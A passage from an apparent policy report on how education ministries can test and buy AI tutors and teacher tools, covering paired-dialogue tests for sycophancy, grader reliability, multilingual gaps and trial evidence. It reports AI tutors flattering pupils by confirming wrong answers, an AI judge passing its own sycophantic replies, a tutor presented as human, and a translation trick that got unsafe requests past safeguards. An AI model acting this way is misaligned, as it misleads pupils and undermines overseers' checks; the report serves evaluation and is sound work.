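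Role-play is also honest as long as the pupil knows about it. A tutor playing a medieval doctor can recommend bleeding a patient if it drops the role when the pupil sincerely asks whether bleeding works. The English standards require role-play to be limited in time, clearly framed and visually separate from the rest of the lesson. The first Eedi trial reportedly presented an AI tutor as a human, which fails this test. Researchers may justify that for a supervised experiment, but a ministry shouldn't allow it in an ordinary service.

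### Does the tutor sound surer than it should?

A tutor is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about nine times in ten when it claims to be 90 per cent sure. Few tutors give percentages, so pupils have to judge confidence by tone. In the German classrooms, 98 per cent of the voice tutor's replies sounded natural, but only 64 per cent were free of factual errors and misleading omissions. Nine of the 23 children said they trusted its answers to be always correct, although they had just watched a video explaining that it made mistakes, so a general warning at the start is evidently not enough to prevent misplaced trust.

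The studies in this section measure errors and agreement but not calibration, which is whether a tutor sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. A ministry can check this roughly in two ways. Teachers can write about 50 questions that the tutor can't properly answer, such as a word problem with a missing number or a question about a diagram the pupil hasn't sent, and see whether it points out what is missing. Graders can also sort a sample of ordinary replies into plain and hedged ones and compare how often each kind is wrong. If hedged replies are wrong no more often than plain ones, or if the tutor hedges everything, it fails because its hedging doesn't help pupils judge which answers to doubt.

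The English standards discourage phrases like "I think", which makes it slightly harder for a tutor to signal doubt, because "I think it's 12" is the ordinary way to do so. The tutor can instead say "This answer may be wrong, so check it by putting 12 back into the equation", which is also better teaching.

Suppliers needn't fear that admitting errors will drive users away. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students usually excused a tutor's mistakes, particularly when the tutor acknowledged and corrected them. But these students were adults who had noticed the mistakes, and a 12-year-old often won't notice them.

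### A test with paired dialogues

The acceptance test for accuracy can run alongside the one for withholding answers, with the same rules on secret problems and blind grading. Each problem appears in two dialogues. The simulated pupil gives the right answer in one and a common wrong answer in the other, with the same wording and confidence. A tutor that always agrees with the pupil will fail every dialogue with a wrong answer. The dialogues with right answers are needed to detect a tutor that always finds fault, since it would get full marks on wrong answers alone.

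| What the pupil does | What the tutor should do | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently gives the right answer | Confirm it | False correction |
| Confidently gives a common wrong answer | Direct the pupil to the mistake | False confirmation |
| Gives the right answer by an unusual method | Accept the method | False correction |
| Gives a wrong answer, then says "my notes say I'm right" | Keep to the correction, kindly | False confirmation under pressure |
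| Gives the right answer, then says a friend got something else | Keep to the confirmation | False correction under pressure |

The ministry should publish the rates of false confirmation and false correction separately, since an average would hide whether a tutor tends to approve wrong answers or reject right ones. It can also publish the share of problems on which the tutor handled both versions correctly. A tutor that always gave the same verdict would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 25 per cent.

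Graders need a rule for vague replies. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts a question aimed at the actual error as recognising it, but not "Can you go through your steps again?" Asking a pupil to explain a right answer is good teaching too, so each dialogue should continue for a few exchanges before the graders decide. *SafeTutors* (2026), another set of tests for tutors, notes that some failures build up or appear only over several turns.

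Officials can use the arithmetic above to set the pass mark. Suppose they want no more than one in twenty rejected answers to be right, in a class where 30 per cent of answers are wrong. A tutor that catches nearly all the wrong answers can then reject no more than about 2 per cent of the right ones. If it rejects four right answers in a test of 200 problems, its measured rate is 2 per cent, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 5 per cent. So 200 problems are enough to exclude a poor tutor, but a bidder close to the limit needs a longer test.

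A ministry could reasonably set a stricter limit on false confirmation in a programme for pupils who are behind, because these pupils give more wrong answers and so have more chances of a false "well done". The simulated pupils can't reproduce a noisy room or a child who answers in one word, so teachers should also check a sample of conversations from the pilot schools in each language pupils use.

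### When to trust an automated grader

With 200 problems and five kinds of dialogue, teachers would have to read up to 1,000 conversations per bidder. Grading with a language model would save most of that work, but only some of the judgements are simple enough to delegate to it.

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest in which more than 50 research teams competed to build such graders. The graders had to judge how human teachers and AI models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1, responded to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. On whether the tutor had identified the mistake, the most accurate grader matched the human label 88 per cent of the time, but always answering "yes" would have matched 74 per cent. Graders did worse on whether the tutor had offered good guidance, where the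 best matched 71 per cent and a constant "yes" would have matched 53 per cent. Every dialogue contained a pupil's mistake, so the contest didn't test whether graders notice a false correction.

A model should not grade its own replies. When GPT-5.2 acted as judge, it passed all 322 of its own replies that Kasneci and Kasneci finally classed as sycophantic. Using another company's model as the judge doesn't fully solve this, because GPT-5.2 also missed most of Claude's failures. AI judges can be lenient about mathematics as well. In *Cliff* (2026), a strong AI judge seldom rejected a correct solution but accepted about a tenth of the wrong ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the errors made by the best small judges.

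The paired test avoids much of this difficulty, because the ministry already knows which answers are right. The grader only has to decide whether the reply confirmed the pupil's answer, rejected it or did neither. An automated grader is probably good enough for that, once teachers have marked a hundred or more of the same dialogues and found that its marks match theirs. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* calls for the same kind of check against human judgement.

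People should still decide whether a tactful reply has blurred a correction and whether the tutor's confidence was justified. Buyers can use two graders from different companies and have teachers read every case where the graders disagree, plus a random sample of those that both passed. The random sample is easy to leave out, but this kind of check revealed the extra failures in the sycophancy study.

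### What the supplier should disclose

A bidder could mislead a ministry by truthfully describing a tutor as "powered by OpenAI", since the phrase covers both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano, which scored 96 and 38 per cent respectively for sound replies. The tender should therefore require bidders to give the exact name and version of each base model, and to say whether the product ever switches to a cheaper one, for example at busy times or for pupils on a free plan. The supplier should keep that record up to date, because the model in the German study changed within weeks.

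When a supplier claims that its tutor is accurate, officials should ask what it measured, whose answers were marked and by whom, and which version of the tutor it tested. "96 per cent accurate" could mean that a model approved its own replies, or that a human tutor reviewed every message, as in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The Department for Education expects evidence for such claims, a risk assessment for every product, and a formal route for complaints. A ministry can go further by attaching the supplier's claims to the contract, so that a false claim is a breach.

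Bidders should also list known failures, such as diagrams the tutor can't read or topics where it often misjudges answers. They will keep that list short if the committee deducts points for everything on it. The committee should instead compare the list with the faults that the ministry's own test finds, and deduct points only for serious faults that the bidder left out. If a bidder warns officials that its tutor has trouble with negative numbers, for example, teachers can cover that topic themselves.

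## Does the tutor work in the languages pupils use?

A tutor that passes the tests for accuracy and withholding answers in English can still fail them in the language its pupils speak. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, had AI models tutor a simulated pupil in seven languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the answer away in 2.5 per cent of the English dialogues and 40.5 per cent of the Telugu ones. Telugu is an Indian language with 96 million speakers. The weaker model that played the pupil may also have struggled with Telugu, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o. Even so, a ministry could not have predicted the Telugu result from the English one.

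### Why tutors do worse in some languages

Language models learn mostly from web text, and little of it is in the languages of poorer countries. In March 2025 English made up 42.8 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI companies use for training. Hindi, with 609 million speakers, made up 0.20 per cent and Telugu 0.02 per cent. All African languages together account for less than 0.5 per cent of documents in another large collection, which excludes English, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

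Classroom language is probably even scarcer. A model may produce fluent Kiswahili but fail to recognise *ukanusho*, a term Kenyan pupils meet in grade 3 for the negative form of a verb. Gupta and colleagues noticed that tutoring in Czech kept switching between formal and informal styles, and they suspect this is because the way Czech teachers talk in class rarely appears online.

Models also read and write text in pieces called tokens. A common English word is often one token, but a model may split a Yoruba or Amharic word into several. AI companies charge by the token and models produce replies one token at a time, so the same explanation costs more and takes longer in these languages. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found that GPT-5 uses 1.54 times as many tokens per word in Swahili as in English, 1.85 times as many in Yoruba and 7.36 times as many in Amharic. A reply that takes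 four seconds in English could take up to half a minute in Amharic.

Counting tokens per word exaggerates the penalty for languages with long words, such as Zulu, and understates it for languages with many short words. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) instead compared whole passages from programming lessons. With the same way of splitting text into tokens, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English, Tamil 2.09 and Yoruba 2.37. The penalty depends heavily on the model. Bengali needed about 4.5 times as many tokens as English with two older open models, while in Somide's count, Amharic's penalty fell to 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4.

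Pupils also mix languages. Roy and colleagues describe English terms as a normal part of programming lessons in Bengali. Mixing may even help the model. *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test of turning questions into database queries, found that most models lost less accuracy in mixed Hindi and English than in Indian languages on their own. But when the tutor mixes in English words, they don't help a child who doesn't know them. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026), about 32 per cent of the words in one model's Indian-language answers were English.

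### Speech is further behind than text

Young children can't type much, so a tutor for them has to recognise speech. Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. *PazaBench* (2026) compared speech models on 39 African languages, and the median error rate in every language family was between 96 and 100 per cent. These medians include the weakest models, so a careful buyer could do better, but perhaps not well enough. *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) pooled 174 hours of existing recordings in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and trained several models on them, the best of which had a word error rate of 38 per cent.

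Children's speech is harder for software to recognise than adults'. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) describes a model adapted with five minutes of preschool speech in each language. The model's word error rate was 47 per cent in Afrikaans and 80 per cent in isiXhosa. Its character error rates were much closer, at 28 and 34 per cent, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong and isiXhosa words are long. If a tutor transcribes a right answer wrongly, it will correct a child who made no mistake, even if its mathematics is sound.

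Speech recognition is more practical for narrower tasks. LIRNEasia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Improve Foundational Literacy and Numeracy* (2025) describes a tool used in more than 30,000 schools in Gujarat that listens to a child read a short passage and reports speed and mistakes. This is easier than following free conversation because the software can compare the child's speech with a known text. Evaluations of whether pupils learn more were still under way.

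A bidder that offers voice should report word error rates for children of the right age, recorded in classrooms, with separate figures for each main regional accent. An average for adults reading aloud in a quiet room is almost useless for predicting the error rate in a grade 2 class.

### How much newer models have improved

The strongest models have closed much of the gap between English and other languages in written tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each current Claude model's score on a translated general-knowledge test as a percentage of its English score. The most capable model, Claude Fable 5.2, reaches 99.2 per cent in Swahili and 98.5 per cent in Yoruba. The cheapest, Claude Haiku 5.5, reaches 94.0 and 87.0 per cent. Anthropic ran these tests itself with the models' thinking effort set to maximum, which would be too expensive for most school tutors to use for every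 reply.

Other studies support this. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) found that newer GPT and Gemini models translated science texts to and from six African languages better than their predecessors, especially whole documents. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests 14 Indian languages, models followed instructions almost as well in Hindi as in English. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) reports that English is no longer every model's best language for facts about India, though models still do worse in most Indian languages than in English.

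Small models, the ones that can run on a phone or tablet without a connection, remain far behind. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested about 120 models on what a teacher of early reading needs to know about English or Kiswahili. One question is how many consonant sounds the letters *dh* stand for in *fedha* (the answer is one). The best models scored above 90 per cent in both languages. The table shows results for two of the smaller models beside earlier results from Gupta and colleagues and from Azime and colleagues, and a test of health claims from *AfrIFact* (2026).

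| Source | Task and model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Three teaching tasks, average of six models | 71% | Hindi 63%, Telugu 50% |
| Azime and colleagues | Mathematics, GPT-4.1 | 82% | Average of 14 African languages 60% |
| *AfrIFact* | Checking health claims, GPT-5.2 | 88% | Average of ten African languages 83% |
| Lelièvre and colleagues | Early-reading knowledge, Qwen3.7 Flash (cheap) | 96% | Kiswahili 70% |
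| Lelièvre and colleagues | Early-reading knowledge, Qwen3.5 9B (phone-sized) | 92% | Kiswahili 52% |

The tests differ, so the smaller gap for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4.1 doesn't measure progress precisely. Only Gupta and colleagues tested models in a tutoring conversation, and their models are the oldest in the table. In their multiple-choice task, GPT-4o identified a pupil's misconception almost as well in Telugu (95 per cent) as in English (98 per cent), but its live tutoring score fell from 95 in English to 50 in Telugu. High scores on translated multiple-choice tests are therefore weak evidence that a tutor can teach in a language.

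A product made for a language isn't necessarily better at it than a general-purpose one. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Sarvam 30B, a model trained for Indian languages, trailed Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 in all ten languages compared. English results also don't reliably predict how bidders will rank in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, which used science and maths questions with pictures, the model that came first in English came fourth on average in six Indian languages.

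### Translated tests and tests written in the language

Most of these tests were first written in English. Translating them costs little and gives every language the same questions, but it can make a question awkward or wrong, and the model loses marks for the translator's mistake. Gupta and colleagues used machine translation for most of their tasks and acknowledge that they can't fully separate weak models from weak translations. Translation errors can also favour the local language. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) found that some Indian questions lost part of their meaning in English, which made the English versions harder than the originals.

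Translated questions also keep details from the country they were written for, such as the price of pencils in pounds. A test originally written in the pupils' language starts from what they study and how they phrase it. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) took its questions for grades 5 to 10 from textbooks approved in Nepal, and any ministry could do the same with its own textbooks. The drawback is that such a test may have no English version to compare results with.

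A good solution is to write the questions in the local language first and then translate them into English. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues did this in *NaijaFacts* (2026) with 100 questions on Nigerian population and health statistics, written by native speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. They also asked the same questions about Britain and the United States. In English, eight models averaged about 50 per cent on the British and American versions but 20 per cent on the Nigerian one. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on the others.

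The models mostly didn't know the Nigerian figures in any language, so better Yoruba would not have helped. Official statistics are an extreme case. The best model scored only 26 per cent on them across Africa's 54 countries, compared with 96 per cent on culture and 98 per cent on politics, all in English. A missing fact can be fixed by adding the textbook page to the tutoring layer, but weak Yoruba requires a better base model. A ministry needs to test the same items in both languages to know which fix to ask for.

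### Mother tongue or the language of the exam?

Many pupils speak one language at home and sit their exams in another, often English or French. The evidence for teaching early reading in the mother tongue is strong, and Lelièvre and colleagues cite an international panel's finding that it has large benefits. An AI tutor is of little use to a child who can't yet read if she doesn't understand the language it uses.

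LIRNEasia, a research organisation in Sri Lanka, nevertheless recommends starting with English. Speech tools and teaching materials in Sinhala and Tamil are immature, so an English platform could reach classrooms sooner and give the government experience of running one. But LIRNEasia also reports that only 6 per cent of Sri Lankan grade 3 pupils meet all the basic literacy benchmarks, based on a survey that tested them in Sinhala and Tamil. An English platform may help children learn English, which many of them also need, but it postpones work on literacy in their own languages, the problem that justified the project.

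The case for the exam language gets stronger as pupils get older. A 15-year-old who understands fractions only in Hausa will lose marks on an English paper that asks for the "common denominator". A tutor can explain in Hausa, give the English term beside the Hausa one, and set practice questions in English, which a textbook can't easily do. Ministries could require explanations in the mother tongue in the early grades, in both languages in the middle grades, and mainly in the exam language near the exam, with the other language always available on request. Officials should decide this before the tender, or the supplier will offer whichever language its model handles best.

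### Four languages a tender must name

A supplier can truthfully describe a tutor as "available in Hausa" when only the menus are in Hausa. The tender should therefore set a separate language requirement for each of four parts of the tutor.

| Part | What it includes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Buttons, instructions, error messages | Watch pupils who read only that language use it |
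| Content | Exercises, stored explanations, glossary | Teachers review a sample from each grade |
| Conversation | What pupils may write or say, and what the tutor replies | The ministry's tests, including mixed language |
| Safety filter | Harmful material and signs of distress | Local phrases and slang, with misses and false alarms counted |

A language rule for one part of a tutor doesn't cover the others. Odisha requires content to be in Odia, for example, but that doesn't ensure that a tutor can discuss it in Odia. The tender should also specify when the tutor may use another language in conversation. Anthropic advises developers to set the reply language in the standing instructions instead of letting the model infer it, which should stop one English word from switching a whole lesson into English. The instructions themselves can stay in English, since English instructions worked better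 on average than translated ones in most of the tasks Gupta and colleagues set.

Bidders are most likely to neglect the safety filter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training text. The share that got past a leading model's safeguards rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent. Developers list as many as 119 languages for newer filters, but have trained them largely on machine-translated English examples, which are unlikely to include the words a Kenyan teenager uses for self-harm.

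A tutor can also seem safe because it handles a language poorly. *AfriGuard* (2026) examined how models answered unsafe requests in African languages and found that many replies were harmless only because they were garbled or incomplete. A test that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would give such a model a good score. Graders should therefore record whether the tutor understood the request and declined it clearly.

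The filter's settings need the same care. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) concerns software that sorts text and passes uncertain cases to a person, much as a filter alerts a teacher. It recommends setting the threshold for passing on a case separately for each language, because a single threshold based on data from all languages combined hides how poorly it works for some of them.

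### Is a gap of 12 points real?

Suppose a tutor handles 90 per cent of 200 test items correctly in English and 78 per cent of the same items in the local language. The gap is 12 points. If these were two unrelated sets of questions, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

The gap would be 12 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 19. Part of that uncertainty exists because one set might, by chance, contain harder questions than the other.

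Matched items remove this source of error, because a hard question is hard in both languages. What matters is the items on which the two results differ. Suppose the tutor gets 154 items right in both languages, 26 right only in English, 2 right only in the local language and 18 wrong in both. The totals are still 180 and 156, but the margin is now:

1.96 × √[26 + 2 − (26 − 2)² ÷ 200] ÷ 200 ≈ 0.05

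The range narrows to between 7 and 17 points. To get the same precision from unrelated questions, the ministry would need more than 400 in each language. The 26 items that failed only in the local language can also help the ministry find causes of the gap. If 15 of them involve fractions, the supplier may be able to close much of the gap with a better glossary.

Testing the same questions in more languages doesn't add new ones. *AfriSyCo* (2026) reports 1,415 results across seven models and six African languages, but cautions that they all come from 100 source questions. If those questions cover too little geometry, every language version will have the same gap.

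### Pass marks, graders and language data

Each language needs its own pass mark. The size of the gap between English and another language shouldn't decide whether a tutor passes, because a supplier could shrink it by doing badly in English. With 200 items and a pass mark of 170, a tutor with a true success rate of 90 per cent would pass about 99 times in 100, while one with a true rate of 78 per cent would pass about once in 100.

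A tutor can pass on its overall average while failing in one language. If four fifths of pupils use a language in which the tutor scores 90 per cent and the rest use one in which it scores 78, the average is 87.6 per cent, above a pass mark of 85. Bidders should therefore report every result by language, including leakage, false corrections and missed safety alerts.

Teachers who speak the language should write the items and grade the replies. An early-reading specialist and native speaker who reviewed 138 Kiswahili items for Lelièvre and colleagues edited ten of them, mostly to add correct answers that the automated process had missed. Models that gave those answers would otherwise have been marked wrong. Local graders will also notice when a reply is correct but no child in the district would understand it. They should come from more than one region if the dialects differ.

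Over a year, this work may produce a glossary of school terms, teachers' corrections to thousands of replies, and recordings of children speaking, all of which are scarce. The contract should give the ministry a copy of this material in a common format and the right to share it with universities and rival suppliers, who could then improve their own products. If only the first supplier holds the material, only its tutor will keep getting better in the language.

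Glossaries and corrections are usually safe to publish once somebody has checked them for names. Removing names does not make children's conversations and voices safe to publish, because a voice can still identify a child. Publishing them requires separate consent from parents, and children whose parents refuse must still have access to the tutor. *An End-to-End Approach for Child Reading Assessment in the Xhosa Language* (2025) released 14,971 classroom recordings, each of a single word or letter, which reveals much less than a conversation would. The ministry should keep its test items secret, apart from a small sample such as the 20 per language that Lelièvre and colleagues publish.

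### When strict rules leave no bidders

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and only 57 of them appear in FLORES-200, a collection of translated text that many language tests build on. A ministry that requires spoken conversation in five local languages from day one may receive no bids, or bids from firms that promise whatever the tender asks. Pupils would then have no tutor, even in a language some of them read well. Edwards (2025) warns in *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages* that without major investment AI could widen gaps in learning. A tutor that serves only pupils comfortable in English might widen those gaps.

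Without lowering the standard, officials can divide the contract by language, so that a small firm with an excellent Wolof tutor needn't offer four other languages. They can also require only text at first and add voice once it passes a test. They can publish sample test items a few months before the tender so that firms can practise on them.

For languages that no supplier serves, governments and donors can pay for the missing data. LIRNEasia wants datasets and speech models to stay open so that developers don't repeat each other's work. Devex has reported a $10 million commitment from donors to include African languages in AI models, and countries that share a language could split the cost. But the Ewe results suggest that 174 hours of recordings are not enough for free conversation, and a child in grade 2 today may have left primary school before the data lead to a usable tutor.

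Until then, a ministry can use AI in those languages if an adult checks the output before pupils see it. In a blog post on fitting AI tools to local curricula, EdTech Hub (2026) describes a project that adapted science and maths materials this way in Benin, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo. AI tools produced the first version, local reviewers corrected it, and a translation team then revised it.

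## What should be demanded of AI tools for teachers?

A ministry can relax some of the earlier demands for teacher-support tools, because a teacher can correct the output before a pupil sees it. A lesson-planning tool may give full solutions, for example, and a teacher can fix a clumsy sentence in Hausa. But the result also depends on the teacher, so a ministry has to find out whether its teachers have the time and knowledge to catch mistakes.

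### When can a teacher catch the mistakes?

The share of worksheets that reach pupils with a mistake is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that teachers miss. Suppose a tool gets 10 per cent of worksheets wrong, and wary teachers catch four in five errors. Pupils then see mistakes in 2 per cent of worksheets. If a better tool gets 3 per cent wrong, but teachers come to trust it and catch only one error in five, pupils see mistakes in 2.4 per cent.

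Teachers also have difficulty checking the answers they need most. *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2025) describes a pilot of TheTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone. About 48 per cent of the questions were requests to clarify subject content, and only 21 per cent were about lesson planning. A teacher who has to ask how to divide fractions can't easily tell whether the explanation is correct.

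Something similar happened in Rwanda, where primary teachers have had to teach in English since 2019. Rising Academies, the organisation behind Tari, expected teachers to plan lessons with it, but *Teachers-in-the-Lead* (Burgess, 2026) reports that they mostly used it for help with English, and that some privately rehearsed their pronunciation before pupils arrived. A 2018 study had found that only 38 per cent of the teachers likely to be affected had a working knowledge of the language. Tari may well have helped them, but they could hardly check its English.

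Teachers also have limited time to check AI output. A teacher with 60 pupils who spends two minutes checking each AI-marked essay needs two hours for one assignment. Adam and Lester call this kind of reviewing and adapting "hidden labour", and suppliers often leave it out of their claims about time saved.

### How Tutor CoPilot helped weaker tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest completed trial of such a tool that measured what pupils learned. The tool assists professional tutors in the United States who teach maths by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button, and a language model reads the most recent messages, with names removed, and drafts three possible replies. Only the tutor sees the tool, and can edit a draft, ask for new ones or pick another approach, such as a simpler question.

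The trial ran for seven weeks in spring 2024, with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 who were behind in maths. About half the tutors, chosen at random, got the tool. Pupils had to pass an "exit ticket", a short test of the topic, to move on to the next lesson. They passed it in 66 per cent of sessions with a tutor who had the tool and in 62 per cent with a tutor who didn't. Allowing for chance, the true gain could be from 1 to 7 percentage points.

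The tool helped the weakest tutors most. Among the tutors their employer had rated lowest, the pass rate rose from 56 to 65 per cent, and among the least experienced it rose from 61 to 68 per cent. With the tool, both groups did at least as well as the better tutors who worked without it. A ministry with many new teachers would hope for this pattern.

However, the researchers had originally planned to judge the tool by an end-of-year standardised maths test, and they found no significant gain on it. Pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so the test had little chance of showing a gain. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would add 0.024 SD, less than the small gains in Tennessee.

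Tutors didn't use the tool much either. In sessions where a tutor opened it, the estimated gain was 14 points, which implies that tutors opened it in under a third of their sessions. Tutors with access to the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10 per cent more often. SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports this increase as 10 percentage points, which would be a far bigger change, since tutors asked for an explanation in only about 3 per cent of their messages.

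A tutor in a text chat can pause to compare three suggestions, but a teacher facing 50 pupils has to answer aloud at once. The result so far supports giving such a tool to remote tutors or to staff who run small catch-up groups, and is weaker evidence for using it in ordinary lessons.

### Human tutors with AI, or AI alone?

The National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford group that awards badges to well-designed tutoring programmes, published a review of AI tutoring in August 2026. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* sorts products by how much a person is involved. The reviewers think a human tutor with AI support may be at least as effective as one without it. When the AI leads and a person supervises, they think the outcome depends on how schools run the tutoring. They describe the effectiveness of unsupervised AI tutors as unknown.

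Their main argument against leaving pupils alone with an AI tutor is that many never use it. In the two American districts with the literacy tutor, 40 to 47 per cent of the pupils who worked independently never opened the program. Ordinary software has the same problem. Of 181,000 pupils offered a maths platform, 41 per cent never logged on and only 5 per cent reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57 per cent of the variation in use, so adults seem to have a large influence on whether pupils use software.

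The review is right about use, but its favourable view of human tutors with AI support relies heavily on the Tutor CoPilot trial, and Susanna Loeb worked on both the review and the trial. A single trial that found no gain on the year-end test is weak evidence for ranking the approaches. The review also assumes groups of at most four pupils meeting three times a week, which few ministries in poorer countries can afford. The teacher-led Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone do not fit well into any of its categories.

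### Lesson planning in Bogotá

Shaia is a lesson-planning tool for maths teachers. The teacher describes the class, such as whether it includes recent migrants or pupils with disabilities, and chooses from a list the factors that matter most for these pupils. A language model then drafts plans and activities to suit them. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes an ongoing trial in low-income areas of Bogotá, which randomly assigned 70 of 158 public schools to receive the tool and training.

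Their preliminary paper reports gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD after about three months, but neither figure is firm. The researchers could test pupils in only 29 schools before the school year ended, and they didn't choose those schools at random. Some schools had also turned the tool down and been replaced by schools from the control group. When Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales kept only the 20 schools where the original lottery assignment was followed, the estimate fell to between 0.06 and 0.13 SD and was no longer statistically significant. The 0.4 SD figure is based on eight schools.

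Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* reports that, in raw marks, pupils whose schools had Shaia answered 34.8 per cent of the questions correctly, against 31.6 per cent in other schools. The groups had started almost level. Yet the teachers reported little change in how they taught or how long they spent planning, so it is unclear how the tool would have produced the gain. It may have improved lesson content in ways a survey misses, or the gain may be partly due to chance. The researchers planned a final test for late 2026. Munoz Morales's *Teachers or School Leaders?* (2026) describes a second trial, under way in 91 schools in the Dominican Republic, which compares schools where only teachers have Shaia with schools where managers have it too.

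The Bogotá trial shows how hard it is to get teachers to use a tool. The programme offered teachers a launch event, three workshops, four visits and three webinars. About 76 per cent of them tried Shaia at least once, but only 30 per cent attended the minimum amount of training the programme had set. Support made up about three quarters of the programme's cost, and licences made up the rest.

### Minutes saved and learning gained

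Suppliers of planning tools mostly promise to save time, and ChatGPT did so in a randomised trial in England. Whittaker, in *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%*, reports that the trial involved 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools. Those who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 25.3 minutes, or 31 per cent, less on planning. Adam and Lester add that teachers used ChatGPT less as the trial went on.

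A larger trial in Peru found no time saving. *Not Faster, but Better* (Glave, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,269 sixth-grade teachers at 390 public schools in Lima. The trial offered teachers in about half the schools a day of training, a Microsoft Copilot licence and eight months of follow-up WhatsApp messages. These teachers used AI much more than the others but spent just as long on each of seven core tasks. The estimates were precise enough to exclude a large saving. Ezequiel Molina, a World Bank economist who worked on the trial, had told Microsoft that the programme could help teachers "design better and faster lessons".

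The trained teachers did get better at writing instructions for the AI and at spotting weak output, the skill that oversight depends on. Older teachers, who had started furthest behind, gained the most. Microsoft helped pay for the study, but it had little to gain from a finding that its product saves no time.

It isn't clear why the two trials disagree. The English teachers had help with one task, while the Peruvian survey covered the whole job, and a teacher who saves half an hour on planning may spend it on checking or on better worksheets. That could be time well spent, but neither result shows whether pupils learned more. AEA RCT Registry's *AI in the Classroom* lists student outcomes among the Peruvian trial's aims and gives December 2026 as the trial's end date.

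Figures from suppliers and their partners need more care. Lesson Genie, a WhatsApp tool in Pakistan, plans lessons for teachers who have several grades in one room. Burgess reports that planning time dropped from around an hour to one or two minutes. The hour is what teachers said they had spent before, and the one or two minutes cover only producing the plan, not reviewing it. About 200 teachers, many of whom joined partway through, made 514 plans in roughly 100 days, an average of fewer than three each. Even if every plan had saved a full hour, the average teacher would have saved less than three hours over that period.

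| Tool | Time | Pupils' learning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with a guide, England | Planning down 31% | No result reported |
| Copilot with training, Peru | No saving on seven tasks | No result yet |
| Shaia, Bogotá | Little reported change | About 0.2 SD so far, uncertain |
| Lesson Genie, Pakistan | About an hour to a few minutes, before checking | Not measured |
| Tutor CoPilot, United States | Not measured | 4 points more on exit tickets, no significant gain on the year-end test |

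No tool in the table has been shown to both save teachers time and improve learning. A tool that saves time without harming learning could still be worth buying, since heavy planning loads are one reason teachers leave the profession. But the ministry should decide beforehand which benefit it is paying for. Otherwise, a supplier that fails to deliver one will cite the other.

### Tools that mark pupils and observe teachers

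Adam and Lester cite three studies of AI essay marking, with mixed results. In Germany, some models gave consistently higher marks than teachers, and GPT-4 gave particular weight to spelling and punctuation. In Saudi Arabia, AI tools gave lower marks than people did. In the United States, GPT-4's average mark was close to the human average, but it marked weak pupils too high and strong pupils too low. A tool can therefore match the human average and still misjudge weak and strong pupils. These models are old, so a buyer should compare the current product's marks with human marks, separately for weak and strong work.

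A marking tool can also seem more accurate than it is when it is tested only on easy items. In a South African reading test, software scored isiXhosa items with about 95 per cent accuracy, but that figure covers only items on which all three human markers had agreed, which are presumably the easier ones.

AI can also observe lessons. In Peru it scored the quality of teaching about as well as trained observers did, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). Lopez, Molina and colleagues (2026) are interested in this because most poorer countries can't afford to use human observers regularly to help teachers improve. A ministry could also use the scores to decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. A system that matches human observers on average will still misjudge some teachers, and those errors do much more harm in a personnel file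 than in a private suggestion.

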